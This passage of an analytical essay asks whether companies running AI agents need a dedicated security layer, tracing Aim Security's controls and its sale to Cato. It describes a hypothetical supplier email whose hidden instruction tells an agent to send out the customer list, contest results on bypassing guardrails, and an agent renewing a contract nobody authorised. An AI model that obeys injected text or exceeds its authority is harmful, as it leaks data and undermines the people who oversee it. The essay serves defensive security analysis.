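Much of this use may be limited. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey of large companies, found that 51% reported having agents in production but only 24% had what the vendor would call a true agent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reported that a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which included smaller companies, found 12% scaling up agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

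Gruss was right that companies were worried. In the second quarter of 2026, 92% of the large American companies in KPMG's survey (2026) cited concerns about data security, privacy and risk. But they were deploying agents anyway, with precautions. By the third quarter of 2025, more than three in five leaders were keeping people involved in agents' work because they didn't trust the agents, up from 45% a quarter earlier, and more were restricting what agents could access.

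## Do companies need a separate security layer for AI?

Companies that run AI agents probably need most of the controls Aim recommended, but they may not need to buy them as a separate product. The best argument for new tools is that older security tools can't determine whether an agent's next action fits what its user asked for. Gruss has not argued on record for a separate layer, so the case for one comes from Getz, Coplan and, since the sale, Cato.

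A dedicated AI security layer is a product that sits between a company and all its AI tools. It records how employees and agents use them, applies the company's rules, and can block a harmful prompt, answer or action.

### Aim's case for a new category

In his launch post, Getz wrote that securing generative AI required "more than a new feature in a generic security tool". He said Aim's customers most wanted a dedicated platform so that they could see which AI apps their staff used and be alerted when someone entered sensitive data. In the post on the sale, he described AI as a separate foundation of security, alongside networks, endpoints (devices such as laptops), identity, data and the cloud.

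Customers' wishes show that Aim had a market, but not that a general tool couldn't do the job. Cato Networks later gave a more technical reason when it announced its AI products in March 2026. It argued that traditional controls inspect files, user behaviour and access to applications, and were not designed for conversations with AI. When Noa pastes a contract into a chatbot, a web filter may record that she visited the site and an identity system may record a valid login, but neither inspects the text she pasted. A general security company can fill this gap by adding a feature, which is roughly what Cato did by buying Aim.

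### Where pattern matching works

Getz called DLP outdated, and he was mostly right about its use on conversations. DLP software can recognise a payment card number because the number has a known length and its last digit can be calculated from the others. Many products can also recognise copies of confidential documents that the company has registered in advance.

Now suppose Noa types that the firm's biggest customer will leave in March unless it gets a better price. The sentence is highly confidential, but it has no number or unusual word for a rule to match. A rule that flagged "price" would flag much of what the purchasing department writes. She might also name the customer in one message and give the discount in another, so that neither looks sensitive alone. AI tools make matching harder still, because they can summarize or translate a document, preserving the confidential information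 while changing nearly every word.

Software that analyses meaning has a better chance of catching these cases, and Cato Networks' product page *AI Security* describes checks that keep the context of a whole conversation. But such software has to interpret the text, and it can get it wrong. For card numbers, national identity numbers and passwords in a standard format, matching is cheaper and easier to audit. Cato evidently agrees that DLP is still useful, since the website where Simonovich published *ReLeak* also advertises Cato's own DLP product.

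### Aim's four controls

Coplan set out Aim's plan for securing agents in August 2025. A company should first list its agents, recording where each came from and what it connects to. It should then review their access, including the tools and data each agent can use and the identity it works under. It should log every action the agents take. Finally, it should check agents while they run, to detect risky behaviour, counter malicious prompts and keep each agent to actions that suit its role.

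Coplan wanted the inventory to help a company decide which agents to control first. He suggested noting whether a person starts the agent, where it runs and how much autonomy it has. As an example, he ranked a coding assistant on a developer's machine as less risky than a background agent working across live systems. That ranking is doubtful, because Aim had disclosed the Cursor flaw that same summer.

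Coplan also distinguished deterministic approaches, which use fixed rules, from dynamic ones, which use checks that depend on context. Fixed rules work if the company tightly limits what an agent can connect to and do. But companies adopt agents partly for their ability to reason, he argued, so agents will sometimes behave in ways that no rule covers. He therefore wanted security software to assess an agent's intent and control its actions as they happen.

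Aim sold software for the dynamic approach, and Coplan's post favours it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, treats the two approaches as complementary. A fixed policy can block an unapproved destination or enforce a payment limit, while a model that reviews actions can flag doubtful ones for a person to decide on. OpenAI advises against relying on the reviewing model alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

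In *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts After Login*, Hussain (2026) set out a plan for Cato similar to Coplan's, but added human approval. He recommended it for deletions, payments, bulk messages and calls to outside services.

### A supplier's email and a customer file

Suppose Noa's company has an agent for supplier disputes that can read her mailbox, open shared folders and send email. She asks it to answer the morning's messages from suppliers. One of the messages is fake and contains a hidden instruction for the agent to attach the customer list to its reply.

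The inventory would help only before the email arrived. It would show that the agent exists, who owns it, and that it can read internal files, receive text from outsiders and send messages. The inventory wouldn't stop the attack, but without one the security team might not know it had an agent to protect.

In the access review, someone should ask why an agent for supplier disputes can open the customer folder. If the company removes that access, the customer list is safe even if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and no software has to recognise the attack. This doesn't work if the agent needs the folder, for example because it also answers customers' complaints.

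The log would record that the agent read the email, opened the list and tried to send it. Logging alone wouldn't stop the agent from sending the list, but the company could use the log to find out which customers to warn.

A check at the moment of sending could stop the attack with a fixed rule, such as one that no file from the customer folder may leave the company. The rule would work however persuasive the hidden line was, and an ordinary mail server or DLP product could probably enforce it. But it would also block the list when a colleague had to send it to the auditors, and it would miss the data if the agent copied customers' names and complaints into the body of the email.

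A check that uses context would compare the planned message with Noa's request. She asked for replies to suppliers and never mentioned customers, and the idea of sending the list came from an outsider's email. The software could block the message on those grounds and still let the auditors have their file. An attacker might get past it with a more plausible story, such as a supplier asking which customers received faulty goods so it could issue a credit.

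Fixing the agent's access helps most in this example and needs the least new technology. Of these measures, only the context check is hard to provide with older tools. Even if a block stops the agent from sending sensitive data, some risk remains because, as OpenAI points out, the agent has already read the data and might disclose it by another permitted route.

### Would tighter permissions be enough?

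A company with a limited budget could reasonably spend it on permissions before buying software that reads prompts. That would follow David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do, and would also have dealt with the salary spreadsheet.

But an agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company may allow payments to that vendor and of that size, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. Removing its access to the payment system would prevent the mistake, but the agent could then no longer pay invoices.

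Identity checks don't help either, because the agent is using its own valid credentials. Valenzuela makes this point in *The Agent Identity Problem*, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and adds that most organisations can't count the agents they have. A company can't tighten the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about.

These are good reasons for an inventory and for checks on individual actions, but weaker ones for a separate product. OpenAI's own remedy for the subscription problem is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments, which a company could build into its payment system.

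### Can AI vendors build the controls in?

Kramer (2026), Cato's chief executive, argued in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*, a commentary for Fortune, that model companies shouldn't be left to secure their own models alone. Writing after a breach involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, he said he did not expect them to provide that security. He argued that the team that builds a product is rarely the best one to secure it, because the two jobs require different skills and have different aims.

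Kramer has co-founded three security companies, so he has experience and a stake in the answer. His expectation already looks too strong. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* that Microsoft had introduced "Guardian Agents" to monitor other agents, detect risky behaviour and restrict their access. Microsoft may be an exception because it sells security products as well as AI, but it is a large one, and it makes the assistant on which Aim built its reputation.

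A better argument for an outside product is that most large companies will use agents from several vendors and want to apply the same rules to all of them. *ReLeak* also gives them some reason not to depend on Microsoft alone, because Copilot was vulnerable to three new attacks more than a year after Aim reported EchoLeak.

However, an outside product can't monitor everything. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) warns that agents running inside online business software can escape inspection at a gateway, the point through which a company routes its AI traffic. Cato has dealt with part of this problem through a new program for employees' computers, which Sencicle says covers desktop applications and local agents as well as browsers. But if an agent runs entirely on a software supplier's servers, there may be nothing on Noa's laptop to inspect. Coplan also acknowledged that while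 a security team could control an agent its company had built, it was unlikely to set the policies for a marketing department's Copilot agent. For agents like that, the vendor's controls may be the only ones available.

### How reliable are guardrails?

Gruss himself gave a strong reason to doubt Aim's guardrails. He told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points, and that the blocks had failed because AI is so unpredictable. Aim had to deal with the same unpredictability without Microsoft's inside knowledge of the product.

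One reply is to put the guardrail somewhere the model can't influence. In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, an interview with Zorz (2026), Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says his company puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint might let the agent read data, require approval for a change and refuse a deletion, whatever the agent has concluded. This is sound, but it works only for rules that someone can write in advance, and nobody can write a complete list of the emails that Noa's agent shouldn't send.

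A public contest in September 2025 produced mixed results for guardrails that have to recognise an attack. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, reported that about 98% of the 217 active players completed the introductory task and nearly all got past simple guardrails. Only about 34% solved the final scenario, where defences had several steps, so layers clearly made the attacks harder. But those players got through within ten days, and some of the others may have run out of time or interest rather than been stopped by the defences.

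Cato's latest attempt is AgentSense, a guardrail launched on 17 November to stop harmful actions before an agent carries them out (Cato Networks, 2026). It traces a planned action to either the user or untrusted material, such as a stranger's email. Gruss had wanted agents redesigned to keep user instructions and untrusted material apart, while AgentSense tries to do this from outside the agent. Cato says it can catch attacks that match no known pattern.

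That is the right thing to check, and it would suit the fake supplier's email well, but influence is a matter of degree. Noa's agent has to be influenced by suppliers' emails to answer them. Cato Networks says its AI security engine runs fast checks on every interaction, sends some to specialised models and reserves deeper reasoning for rare cases. If models make the hard decisions, an attacker may be able to mislead them too. Cato's page doesn't give figures for how many attacks AgentSense misses or how much legitimate work it blocks, and a buyer would need both.

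Instead, the company publicly offered $10,000 to anyone who could hack the tool, as *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 23 November. Inviting attacks is better than only asserting that a product works, but an unclaimed prize would prove little, because skilled attackers may have better-paid things to do. In August, for example, the security company CrowdStrike had announced a contest with a $100,000 prize pool (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). A challenge of this kind also doesn't measure how often the tool interrupts honest work.

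### From separate product to part of a platform

Aim's sale suggests that the function it described was valuable but didn't have to come from a separate company. Cato still sells the technology as a standalone product, but also as part of its larger network and security platform. In the Cato Networks announcement, one customer, Marc Crudgington of Crane Worldwide Logistics, praised it for not being "another console or separate enforcement layer".

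This is in tension with Getz's original pitch to companies in 2024 that a generic security tool with an added feature wouldn't be enough. Cato now warns buyers that specialised tools leave them with separate views of users, agents, network traffic and data, a criticism that would have applied to Aim when it was independent. Getz could fairly reply that Cato bought a whole product and its team, which is more than adding a feature. In his post on the sale, he also promised that Aim would keep supporting customers whatever other technology they used.

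If the two are combined and Noa's agent tries to send a file to a strange address, the security team can look at the agent's instructions, the network connection and her laptop's recent activity in one place. The drawback is that the company depends more on one supplier, whose AI checks may not be the best available.

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, also expects larger platforms to absorb much of the AI security market. He told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that the field resembled the early market for fraud detection, in which companies bought scattered tools until they realised they needed a single decision at the moment of payment. He thinks the lasting AI security products will be those that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf. He expects most software for reviewing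 AI systems' security settings to become a feature of other platforms, and standalone detection of prompt injection to become part of gateways and the model providers' own guardrails.

Care pointed to three acquisitions in 2026 as evidence that consolidation had begun: Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono, and Check Point moved to acquire Cyata. All three involved security for the identities of agents and machines, so they are weaker evidence about products like Aim's than Aim's own sale is. Funding for security start-ups rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, which shows that investors are still interested, but the money went into fewer and larger deals.

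If Care is right about Coplan's four controls, the access review will mostly come with products that companies already own, while the checks on running agents will still be worth paying for separately. Noa's employer could then start with the tools in its existing contracts and look for a specialised product when it wants to let an agent send email without her approval.
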